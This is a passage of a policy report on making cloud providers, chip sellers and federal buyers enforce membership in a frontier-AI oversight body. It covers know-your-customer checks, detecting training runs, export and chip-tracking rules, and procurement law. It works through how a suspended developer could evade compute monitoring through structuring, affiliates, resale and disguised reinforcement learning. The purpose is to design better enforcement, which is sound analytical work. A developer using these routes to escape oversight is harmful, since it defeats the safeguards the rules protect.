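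Companies already give most of these details to their banks, so collecting them should be easy. Financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. Cloud providers would spend far less, because only a few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Enforcement may be the harder part. Egan and Heim point out that US regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

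Affiliates are a harder problem for a membership rule than for a bank. Suppose that Calder Labs, the invented developer from the last section, is suspended. It funds a start-up, takes 20% of the shares and signs a contract that entitles it to any model the start-up trains. The start-up is not a subsidiary, so it is not listed under Calder in the register, and a provider that asked only about large shareholders would let the training run begin. The provider should also ask who is paying for the chips and who will receive the trained model. The start-up could lie, but a false written answer would give the provider a reason to end the contract and would give the oversight body evidence against Calder.

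Resellers need a similar rule. A reseller rents chips wholesale and rents them out again, so the original provider knows only the reseller. The provider could require the reseller to make the same checks and identify any client whose use exceeds a set amount.

### What American law requires so far

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making some of these checks compulsory. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), American firms that rent out computing infrastructure and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers used the infrastructure for large AI training runs. The Secretary of Commerce could grant exemptions and could prohibit or restrict customers from certain countries. The duty to report depended on what the provider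 knew. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included an awareness of high probability, which the department could infer from wilful blindness, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by choosing not to add up its customers' bills.

The proposal rested on two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, required the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer rules against foreign hackers, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The second was President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI (Executive Order 14110), which Trump revoked in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and the department does not appear to have completed it since.

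Even a final version of the plan to verify foreign customers would have done little for a membership rule, because most of the developers that an American body wants to enrol are American. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to domestic developers, which they thought would probably require new legislation. They also noted critics' concern that verifying every foreign customer, however small, would threaten privacy and the competitiveness of American providers. A rule that covered only frontier training would avoid most of that criticism.

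Congress has concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips they are barred from buying. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill would extend export controls to remote use of American technology where that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The think tank IAPS argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a separate proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign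 adversaries to the Commerce Department. None of these bills addresses whether American developers belong to any organization.

BIS then acted without the new law, through a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main condition, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to or for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. TechCrunch estimates that this is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

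A membership rule could borrow several parts of this. The words "to or for" would cover Calder's start-up, which trains a model for someone else. The rule also takes account of the customer's ultimate parent. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects chip sellers to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the seller must resolve that red flag before going ahead. Foreign providers that want American chips will therefore have to keep ownership records, which they could also use to check membership.

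The legal basis is less certain. When it announced the Senate bill in December 2025, Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that BIS had no authority to require a licence for this kind of access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself had advised that providing computational capacity fell outside the export rules, and had lobbied for the bill. Yet BIS now says the ban has applied since 2023, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If BIS needed a contested reading of the law to reach Chinese customers, it could hardly use the same law to make an American developer join a private body.

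### How much compute, and for what

Most of the evidence a provider needs is in its billing system. Because the provider charges by the chip and the hour, it knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. It can multiply these figures by the chips' rated speed and by an assumed utilization, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. Heim and colleagues call the result the theoretical compute budget. It is a rough ceiling on the compute used for any single job, since the customer may have divided the chips among many jobs or left some idle. Measurements from the machines give a closer figure and help show what kind of work the customer is doing.

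| What the provider can observe | What it reveals | Whether providers have it | How a customer could disguise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips ordered and hours used | The most compute the customer can have used | Yes, for billing | Very difficult |
| Traffic between machines | Which chips are working on the same job, and in what pattern | Usually | Possible, but it slows the work |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working | Usually | Possible, at substantial cost |
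| Activity counters on the chips | A close count of operations | Some providers | Possible, but it slows the work |
| Code and training data | What the model is and what it learns from | No, by design | Not applicable |

Some customers rent bare machines and install all the software themselves. The provider can then see little of what happens inside the machines, but it still controls the network.

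In a 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to be recognizable because tens of thousands of chips would work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with one another in regular ways and hardly communicate with the internet, whereas a model that answers the public's questions must constantly exchange data with its users. Scientific simulations and graphics also use AI chips, but probably with patterns of their own. Six commercial providers interviewed for the paper said they often already collect data on such patterns to improve their services.

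The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. Researchers at MIT published technical data on more than 3,000 jobs, and a classifier trained on this data was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten model designs an AI job used. Heim and colleagues say a commercial provider might do worse, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software than real customers would use, and on only a few types and sizes of machine. Also, nobody in these experiments was trying to hide anything.

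Even a classifier that is right 95% of the time, about both frontier training and other jobs, would produce many false alarms. If a provider runs 1,000 large jobs and ten are frontier training, the classifier will flag nine or ten of the ten, but also about 50 of the other 990, so more than four out of five alarms will be false. If the provider first excludes every job with fewer than 5,000 chips, and this leaves 50 jobs including the same ten, there will be only about two false alarms. A crude filter by size is therefore more useful than a small improvement in the classifier.

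These mistakes do less harm under an access condition than under a duty to report every training run to the government. The provider can check the register as soon as it has identified a customer, and it does not need to classify members in good standing. A false alarm matters only if it concerns a non-member, such as a drug company that runs large simulations. The provider should ask that company for an explanation and have an engineer compare it with the technical data. It should refuse more chips only if the explanation does not match the data, and report the case if it suspects the customer has lied. An automatic cut-off would be faster, but the drug company might lose weeks of work because its software resembled training.

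### One run, four providers

Suppose that Calder, still under suspension, wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the total above which Biden's order required developers to report. It rents Nvidia H100s, which have a rated speed of 989 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and it achieves 40% utilization. The run then needs

10²⁶ / (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours,

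which is 32,000 chips for about 91 days. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the rent comes to $140 million.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same run takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization, but 38,000 would be enough if each chip is rated at 989 teraFLOP per second. A customer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic can get up to twice as many operations from each chip. A provider that knows only how many chips a customer used and for how long could easily misjudge the amount of compute by a factor of two, so it should start asking questions well below the threshold.

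If Calder rents all 32,000 chips from one provider, that provider can detect the run from its bills. If Calder splits the work equally among four providers, each rents out 8,000 chips and sees only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold, so all four could follow the rule and still let the run go ahead.

Egan and Heim call this "structuring", after the bank customers who split their money into deposits below $10,000, the amount at which banks had to report them. Calder's easiest method is to use the providers in turn, training on 32,000 chips at the first for 23 days, then copying the unfinished model to the second and continuing there. The copy would be about 8 terabytes for a model with 500 billion parameters, at 16 bytes per parameter for the model and the training software's working data, and a 100-gigabit connection can carry that in 11 minutes. But each provider would see 32,000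 chips running at a rate that would reach 10²⁶ FLOP within three months. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure the rate of use as well as the total.

If Calder uses all four at once, the rate at each provider is also too low to stand out. The work is harder to organize, because the four sites have to keep correcting one shared model. Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that training a large system required chips in one place. Each full exchange of corrections for 500 billion parameters, at two bytes apiece, is a terabyte of data. An ordinary run sends little data to the outside, so regular traffic on this scale could expose Calder. Exchanging corrections less often would make the traffic harder to notice but might make the training less efficient.

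Heim and colleagues also argue that the threshold itself discourages structuring. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above what current models use, a developer would have to split the next one among more than ten providers, and few firms can supply enough chips. This reasoning works for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but Calder's run only just reaches the threshold, so two providers would be enough to hide it.

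A lower threshold would help. If each provider questioned any non-member that used 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, about what 3,200 H100s running throughout would use, all four would notice Calder without sharing any records. This would also stop Calder from avoiding notice by working more slowly at a single provider, where 8,000 chips reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. But providers would have to question more firms that have nothing to do with frontier AI, and a patient developer could divide its work further. To find the run reliably, someone has to add up Calder's use across all providers.

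The November rule avoids the problem of totals by limiting how much computing power a customer can use at one time, which a provider knows before the customer has trained anything. However, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the same limit in a membership rule would affect many firms that could never train a frontier model. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share work as a unified whole. That should cover a customer spread over several sites by one provider, but it might not cover a customer using four separate providers.

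### Who could pool the records

The four providers could compare records, but each would learn about its rivals' largest contracts, and competitors who exchange such information can violate antitrust law. Egan and Heim wanted the government to publish guidance on what cloud firms may share for this purpose. Having the oversight body compare the records would be worse, because its members compete with the customers. A rival that knew how many chips a developer had rented, and when the rental began, would have a good idea of how large the developer's next model will be and when it might appear.

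A government agency could demand the records by law and punish leaks. Heim and colleagues suggest a central office for AI in the Commerce Department, which would also deal with compute providers. Foreign customers might not trust it because, as the same paper reports, the US government used its foreign intelligence powers in 2022 to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. If Congress passes a statute, an agency is still the best place for the records. Without a statute, the providers could pay an independent clearing house that has no developer or cloud firm on its board, though they should ask the antitrust authorities about the arrangement first.

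The clearing house would need little information, because each provider could first leave out every customer that was a member in good standing. OpenAI's providers, for example, would not report its compute use as long as it remained a member. For each remaining customer, a provider would send the legal identity of the customer and its ultimate parent, the type of chip, the chip-hours each week and the largest number of chips in use at once. The clearing house would tell the oversight body only that a particular company had crossed the threshold. It could delete each record after a year or two, when the information would no longer help to identify a run.

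With some simple mathematics, the clearing house could find Calder's total without learning what any one provider had rented to it. Each provider splits its figure into two random numbers that add up to it, and sends them to two separately managed computers. In units of 10²⁴ FLOP, each of Calder's providers has a figure of 25:

| Provider | Sent to computer 1 | Sent to computer 2 | Actual figure |
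|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | −36 | 25 |
| B | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| C | −40 | 65 | 25 |
| D | 30 | −5 | 25 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Neither computer can work out a provider's figure from the numbers it receives, but the two totals add up to 100, or 10²⁶ FLOP. More complex versions of this technique reveal only whether the sum is above the threshold. The managers of the two computers must not cooperate, and someone would still have to audit the providers, because the technique can't detect false figures.

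Pooling also depends on ownership checks. If Calder rents from the four providers through four companies with no visible connection, the clearing house will record four small customers and have no reason to add them together. Contracts could require each customer to declare everything it rents elsewhere, including through affiliates. This would not stop a determined liar, but most developers have investors and lawyers who would rather not sign a false statement.

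### Training that does not look like training

Even complete records may be misleading, because the large, steady run that Heim and colleagues describe is mostly pre-training. In this first and traditionally longest stage, a model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers then refine the model, often through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same work chips do when a finished model answers users' questions.

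If a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP on reinforcement learning and uses four fifths of it to generate attempts, a classifier might count 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP as inference and only 2 × 10²⁵ as training. Generating attempts is also easy to split among providers. Each site needs an up-to-date copy of the model and sends back scored attempts, which does not require the fast connections used in pre-training. Heim and colleagues judged classification feasible for large-scale pre-training and inference, but did not make the same claim for reinforcement learning. They also warned that the patterns used for classification would change as training methods did.

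A developer may not need a large pre-training run. It could download another company's open model and spend its compute on reinforcement learning, or improve the results by letting the model work longer on each question. Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme, which made sense in 2023 but would leave a considerable gap in a rule today.

The most reliable method is to count all the compute a non-member uses, whatever it is for. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total use is an upper limit for any single job, so the provider could tell that a large run was possible without classifying the customer's work. The rule would then also affect firms that only use AI on a large scale, such as a company that runs an open model for millions of customers. Making such a firm join a body for developers would be unreasonable, so it could instead apply for an exemption and let an engineer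 inspect its technical data periodically.

BIS faced a similar difficulty with its November rule, which exempts the commercial recommender systems that online retailers and social media companies use. Any such exemption brings back the classification problem, because the provider has to make sure that the firm is still doing what it said. But the provider would have time to investigate each of a handful of known companies, and would not have to judge every job on its machines.

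### A provider that owns part of its customer

A cloud provider has an ordinary commercial reason to keep any customer, but Heim and colleagues are more worried about providers with close financial ties to the developer, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. The provider and the developer both gain if the developer makes rapid progress, so they have an unusually strong incentive to agree on a false report. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

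A provider that owns part of a developer can have much more at risk than the rent. Suppose a provider owns 10% of a developer worth $100 billion, and a suspension would reduce the developer's value by 5%. If the provider enforces the suspension, it loses $500 million on its shares, over three times the rent it would collect for the whole 10²⁶ FLOP run. It would do better to ignore the suspension and pay the $100 million penalty from the earlier example, even if it were certain to be caught.

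Much higher penalties would help, but the provider also controls the evidence. It could classify the run as inference or record the chips as its own internal use. Heim and colleagues propose outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. As a cheaper first step, a membership rule could require the provider to send an outside auditor its chip-hours and electricity use for every developer in which it holds shares, whether or not the developer is in good standing. The auditor could compare the two sets of figures, since 32,000 busy chips use far more power than idle ones. It should also be able to visit the data centre at short notice.

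When a developer runs its own data centre, only its chip suppliers are left to apply the condition.

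## Chip suppliers: conditions at the sale and after it

xAI built its own data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, so no cloud provider could have stopped it from training a model there. Before SpaceX bought the company, it was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from a research institute that tracks the industry. An access condition can reach a firm like this only while it wants more chips.

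### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The unit, the H100-equivalent, compares chips by rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which can differ from real performance. The estimates are also rough, with most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* running from about two thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it.

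Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this compute, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Much of it does other work, such as choosing advertisements. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips between them:

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Main owners | Who could refuse it |
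|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Cloud providers |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Amazon, Google | Cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | Google | Mainly the firms that make Google's own chips |
| Meta's AI lab | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Meta | Nvidia and other chip sellers |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | xAI | Nvidia |

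Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that is on its own chips, called TPUs (Epoch AI, *Who owns the world’s compute?*). The TPUs Google holds therefore make up nearly a fifth of the world total.

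A condition on Nvidia's sales would thus directly affect mainly Meta and xAI. Google could keep using TPUs unless the companies that help produce them, such as Broadcom and TSMC, also refused to supply it. But about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, so their refusal would hurt many customers who have nothing to do with frontier training.

These positions can change quickly. Virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute still belonged to their cloud partners in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), but Anthropic has planned to buy a large number of TPUs. Google would then be its chip seller as well as its cloud provider and competitor. xAI has agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A rule that classified each company once, as either a developer or a supplier, would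 soon be out of date.

### From the designer to the data centre

Several companies may handle a chip before a developer uses it. Nvidia designs it and TSMC makes it. A server maker such as Dell builds it into a machine, which a reseller may then sell. Nvidia's immediate customer is often the server maker, so a clause in Nvidia's contracts would bind Dell but not Calder Labs. Nvidia would have to require the server maker to check the register of members before a large sale and to make its resellers do the same.

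The definition of a large sale should count all the chips the buyer already has. If the limit applied to single orders, Calder could buy 3,000 chips from each of ten resellers without exceeding it. Sellers could report big deliveries to the clearing house that pools the cloud providers' records, and the clearing house would then add the chips a buyer owns to those it rents.

Resale is a harder problem. Suppose a member in good standing buys 20,000 chips and sells them to Calder two years later. Calder has signed nothing with Nvidia, and Nvidia could not enforce its patents against Calder because of *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark had sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who promised not to reuse or resell them, then sued a company that bought the empty cartridges and refilled them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when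 it sold the cartridge, so it could not use patent law against the refiller. Lexmark might still have had a claim against the customers who broke their promise.

The penalty for reselling chips to a non-member would have to fall on the member that sold them. Its purchase contract could require it to check the register before any resale and to pay damages if it sold to a non-member, and the oversight body could suspend it for such a sale. Lenders might object, because some data centres borrow against their chips, and a bank that seized the chips could sell them only to members. A supplier that leased its chips would have more control, because it would still own them and could take them back after a breach.

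Suppliers also keep some influence through repairs, but not much. If 5% of Calder's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 171,000 of the original 200,000 would still work after three years.

Software gives chip suppliers more control after a sale. Nvidia sells its chips but only licenses the software that runs them, and a licence can limit how the customer uses it. Since 2017, its licence for the drivers of GeForce gaming cards has forbidden most use in data centres. A similar term could deny new software to a suspended developer, although the versions already on its machines would keep working. The term should still allow security updates, because a suspended developer may hold a dangerous model that would be easier to steal without them.

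### The AI Diffusion Rule

The nearest precedent for a chip condition is an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department's BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained shut out. The rule capped most other countries at about 50,000 H100s each for 2025 to 2027, though orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap.

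A company could avoid the cap if BIS approved it as a "validated end user". For a company with headquarters in the United States or an allied country, one approval covered data centres in most of the world, so it did not need a licence for each shipment. In return it had to meet security standards for its buildings, networks and staff, report regularly to BIS and accept on-site reviews. It also had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company had to keep at least half of it in the United States.

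These limits applied to the company's total, so they still applied after each purchase. An American cloud firm with a million H100-equivalents had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States and could put at most 70,000 in a country such as Malaysia. To put 100,000 there, it had to expand its total to about 1.43 million. Companies from outside the allied group could apply for a narrower approval, which allowed up to about 320,000 H100s per country over two years.

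A membership rule could copy much of this. BIS would have judged the buyer once, kept checking it, and stopped future deliveries if it lost its status, and a good-standing requirement would work in much the same way. But the promises covered where the chips were and how well the buyer guarded them, not how a developer tested its models. Export law also couldn't be the legal basis for conditions on domestic sales, such as a sale by Nvidia to a data centre in Tennessee, because it covers chips that leave the country.

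Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. From the start, Nvidia had attacked the rule as misguided. The rule provides a detailed design, but because it was not enforced, it provides no evidence of whether buyers would have kept their promises.

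Nothing as broad has taken its place. The Trump administration has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case, and in November 2026 BIS added its licence requirement for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely. Congress wants to go further. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed in early December to include three chip bills in the annual defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act covers tracking. The package had not yet passed, and in November the administration had not endorsed the three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

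### What a developer can do with the chips it has

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, advised the Commerce Department that control over who uses a chip ends at the first sale. They found that the seller has no way to limit what the chip does after that.

Suppose that Calder owns 200,000 H100s when the body expels it, and that every supplier refuses it from that day. With the speed and utilization assumed for the rented run, its chips deliver in four months

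200,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 10.4 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is eight times the reporting threshold in Biden's order. It is also probably more than xAI used to train Grok 4, a July 2025 model with one of the largest public estimates of training compute, roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Calder could match Grok 4's training run in about ten weeks.

Calder might still not keep up with its competitors. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown four to five times a year, though Epoch AI warns that there is little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. If the trend has continued since Grok 4, a frontier run in December 2026 takes 3.6 to 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Calder's chips would need about a year and a half to two years to do a run that size, and by then frontier runs would use even more compute.

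A company that owned more chips would have more time. xAI planned to expand its Colossus 2 data centre to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At that size, the site alone could finish a training run on the December trend in two and a half to three and a half months, but a run one year further along the trend would take 10 to 17 months. If such a company were refused chips, it could probably still train one more competitive generation of models before it fell clearly behind.

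How serious this delay is depends on the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to penalize a company that wants to lead the market, refusing to sell it chips works within a year or two. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of the last two years. After one year without deliveries, a developer planning the same growth would have only a quarter of the compute it expected, and after two years a sixteenth. That prospect might make it join the body well before any supplier refused it chips. But if a model of today's size is already dangerous, refusing to sell Calder more chips doesn't prevent it from building one. Better training methods would also let it do more with the same chips each year.

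The value of what an outsider is denied (*s* in the first section) starts small for a developer that has its own chips and grows with every order it can't place. A seller should therefore apply the membership condition to undelivered orders as well as new ones. Otherwise, a developer could order two years' supply in advance, leave the body and still receive all of it.

### Checking chips after delivery

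The Chip Security Act might offer a way to monitor chips after the sale. Under the version Eastland describes, the Commerce Department would have to require advanced chips sent abroad to have a means of tracking their location or monitoring the buyer's inventory. Inspections, signed statements from companies or a signal from the chip itself could satisfy an earlier text. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that the signal was the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

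The signal method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets its reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, which rules out China. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer.

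The industry has given different accounts of whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this. But on 30 November it announced that it would require some overseas cloud firms to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang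 faces lawmakers*.

So the largest chip seller already imposes conditions that continue after the sale, but for now they cover few chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers just over 100,000 chips, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Even if all of those had been newer chips worth 2.5 H100s each, the software would cover only about 2% of them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a customer that fails to comply.

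Checking a chip's location reveals very little about whether its user is a member. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1 from xAI, the chips stayed in Memphis and only the user changed, so even a perfect tracking system would have recorded nothing unusual. To connect a chip to a member, the seller would also need a record of who owns each serial number and a promise from the owner to name its tenants. Tracking could help detect resale, though. If 20,000 chips a member had bought turned up at an unfamiliar address, the seller would have a reason to ask who was using them.

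Tracking also can't shut chips down. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. If the licence depended on good standing and lasted 30 days, Calder's 200,000 chips could perform at most another 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP after a suspension, a quarter of what they deliver in four months. A suspension would then stop purchased chips almost as quickly as it would cut off cloud services.

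The chips in use today would probably not have this feature, but their share of the world's AI compute would shrink quickly. Total compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, chips sold before the requirement began would provide 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. However, developers that expected to leave the body would keep their older chips, and anyone who physically has a chip has time to look for a way around its lock. Foster's bill does not exist yet, and his reported plan does not mention membership of a safety body.

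### Whether Nvidia would turn a customer away

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has sided against most of the developers that want a standards body. In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier, Huang thanked Trump for "seeing through" such warnings, according to Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*. On 14 September, Trump phoned Huang while he was on stage and objected to a slowdown. Huang agreed and promised it would not happen, according to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*. A few days later, he told CBS News that the industry should go "as fast as we can".

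Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that Huang added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products. He had also said that a company which felt out of control should pause or pace its work. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, considers this close to what the advocates of a slower pace wanted, and considers the CBS remarks a reversal. In both versions, each developer decides for itself whether to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with a rule under which Nvidia would refuse to sell chips to a developer because an outside body had suspended it.

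In July, Nvidia launched its own safety initiative, the Open Secure AI Alliance, with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and others. Raj explains in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* that the founders want to build and share open-source security tools. Nvidia argued that defenders need open models, citing an attack in July during which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found commercial American models unhelpful and turned to a Chinese open one. Open models also suit Nvidia's business, since everyone who runs one needs chips.

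SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance had more than 120 members within about a week, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. The alliance has proposed a confidential exchange where companies would report security incidents and near misses, and it would look for recurring failures. This could be useful, but it does not make the alliance an oversight body, because the proposal includes no tests that developers must pass and no suspension for those that misbehave. If a law let chip sellers choose which safety body their customers must join, Nvidia could choose its own alliance.

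Nvidia's commercial interests are more mixed than Huang's remarks suggest. Suppose Calder orders another 200,000 chips at $30,000 each, or $6 billion in total. When chips are scarce, Nvidia loses little by refusing the order because it can sell the same chips to someone else. Supply was tight in 2026, and the rental price of AI chips had risen by about 30% by May. But once supply catches up with demand, refusing the order would lose Nvidia the whole sale, and the $100 million penalty from the earlier examples would be less than 2% of that amount.

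Refusing to supply a developer could also lose Nvidia business in the longer term. Four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and the biggest cloud firms include Google and Amazon, which design competing chips. Nvidia therefore has good reason to want independent developers as customers. A developer it turned away might switch to AMD or start buying TPUs, and adapt its software so that it no longer needed Nvidia.

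In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before China could. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million on the campaign. Nvidia accepted chip tracking a year later, when a tracking law was already likely and three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to answer senators' questions about chips that had reached China. Its concessions also concerned foreign customers whom the government already distrusted, and refusing an American developer that had broken no law would be more awkward.

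A chip seller would therefore probably not enforce a membership rule for long without a legal duty to do so, except perhaps during a shortage. The law could simply require sellers to check the register before any sale that takes a buyer above a set number of chips, with a penalty proportional to the sale for those that don't. It should apply to every seller, including Google when it sells TPUs, so that no seller loses business to a less careful rival. The three bills in the defence package would not create this duty, since they are meant to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and would not make Nvidia ask American buyers whether they are members.

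## Government contracts: writing membership into federal purchasing

A federal agency can refuse to buy from a developer without persuading Nvidia or a cloud firm to give up a sale. But an official who wants to make good standing in the safety body a condition of a contract needs legal authority to do so, and a losing bidder can challenge the condition in a bid protest.

### Four ways to make the rule

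Congress could write the condition into a statute. Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019 bars agencies from buying certain equipment made by Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies, and from signing contracts with firms that use such equipment in their own business. A similar law could name one oversight body and bar agencies from contracting with any frontier developer that isn't a member.

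The president could require membership by executive order under a 1949 act that allows him to set policies for economical and efficient purchasing, but courts disagree about how much the act covers. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), a federal appeals court allowed President Jimmy Carter to deny large contracts to firms that ignored his wage and price guidelines, because lower prices would save the government money. Three other appeals courts later kept President Biden's Covid-19 vaccination order for contractors' staff on hold, while a fourth sided with him. An order on AI safety would be easiest to defend for models that agencies themselves use, since a model that leaks data or breaks into other systems is a bad purchase. It would be harder to defend for models the government never buys.

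The third route is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for nearly all agencies. A council of the main buying agencies writes it and normally invites public comments first, which can take more than a year. A faster way is to use "class deviations", which let an agency's officials depart from the regulation in a whole category of contracts. The Department of Commerce (2025) describes how, after an executive order and a White House budget office memo on simplifying the FAR, the council released new text and told agencies to adopt it this way within 30 days.

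A single agency could also write its own clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, has done this for AI. Its guidance on rewriting its purchasing rules, GSA (2026), allows a class deviation to add language that an executive order or a budget office memo requires. An agency would therefore have a stronger basis for demanding membership if the White House had instructed it to.

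### One private body and the duty to compete

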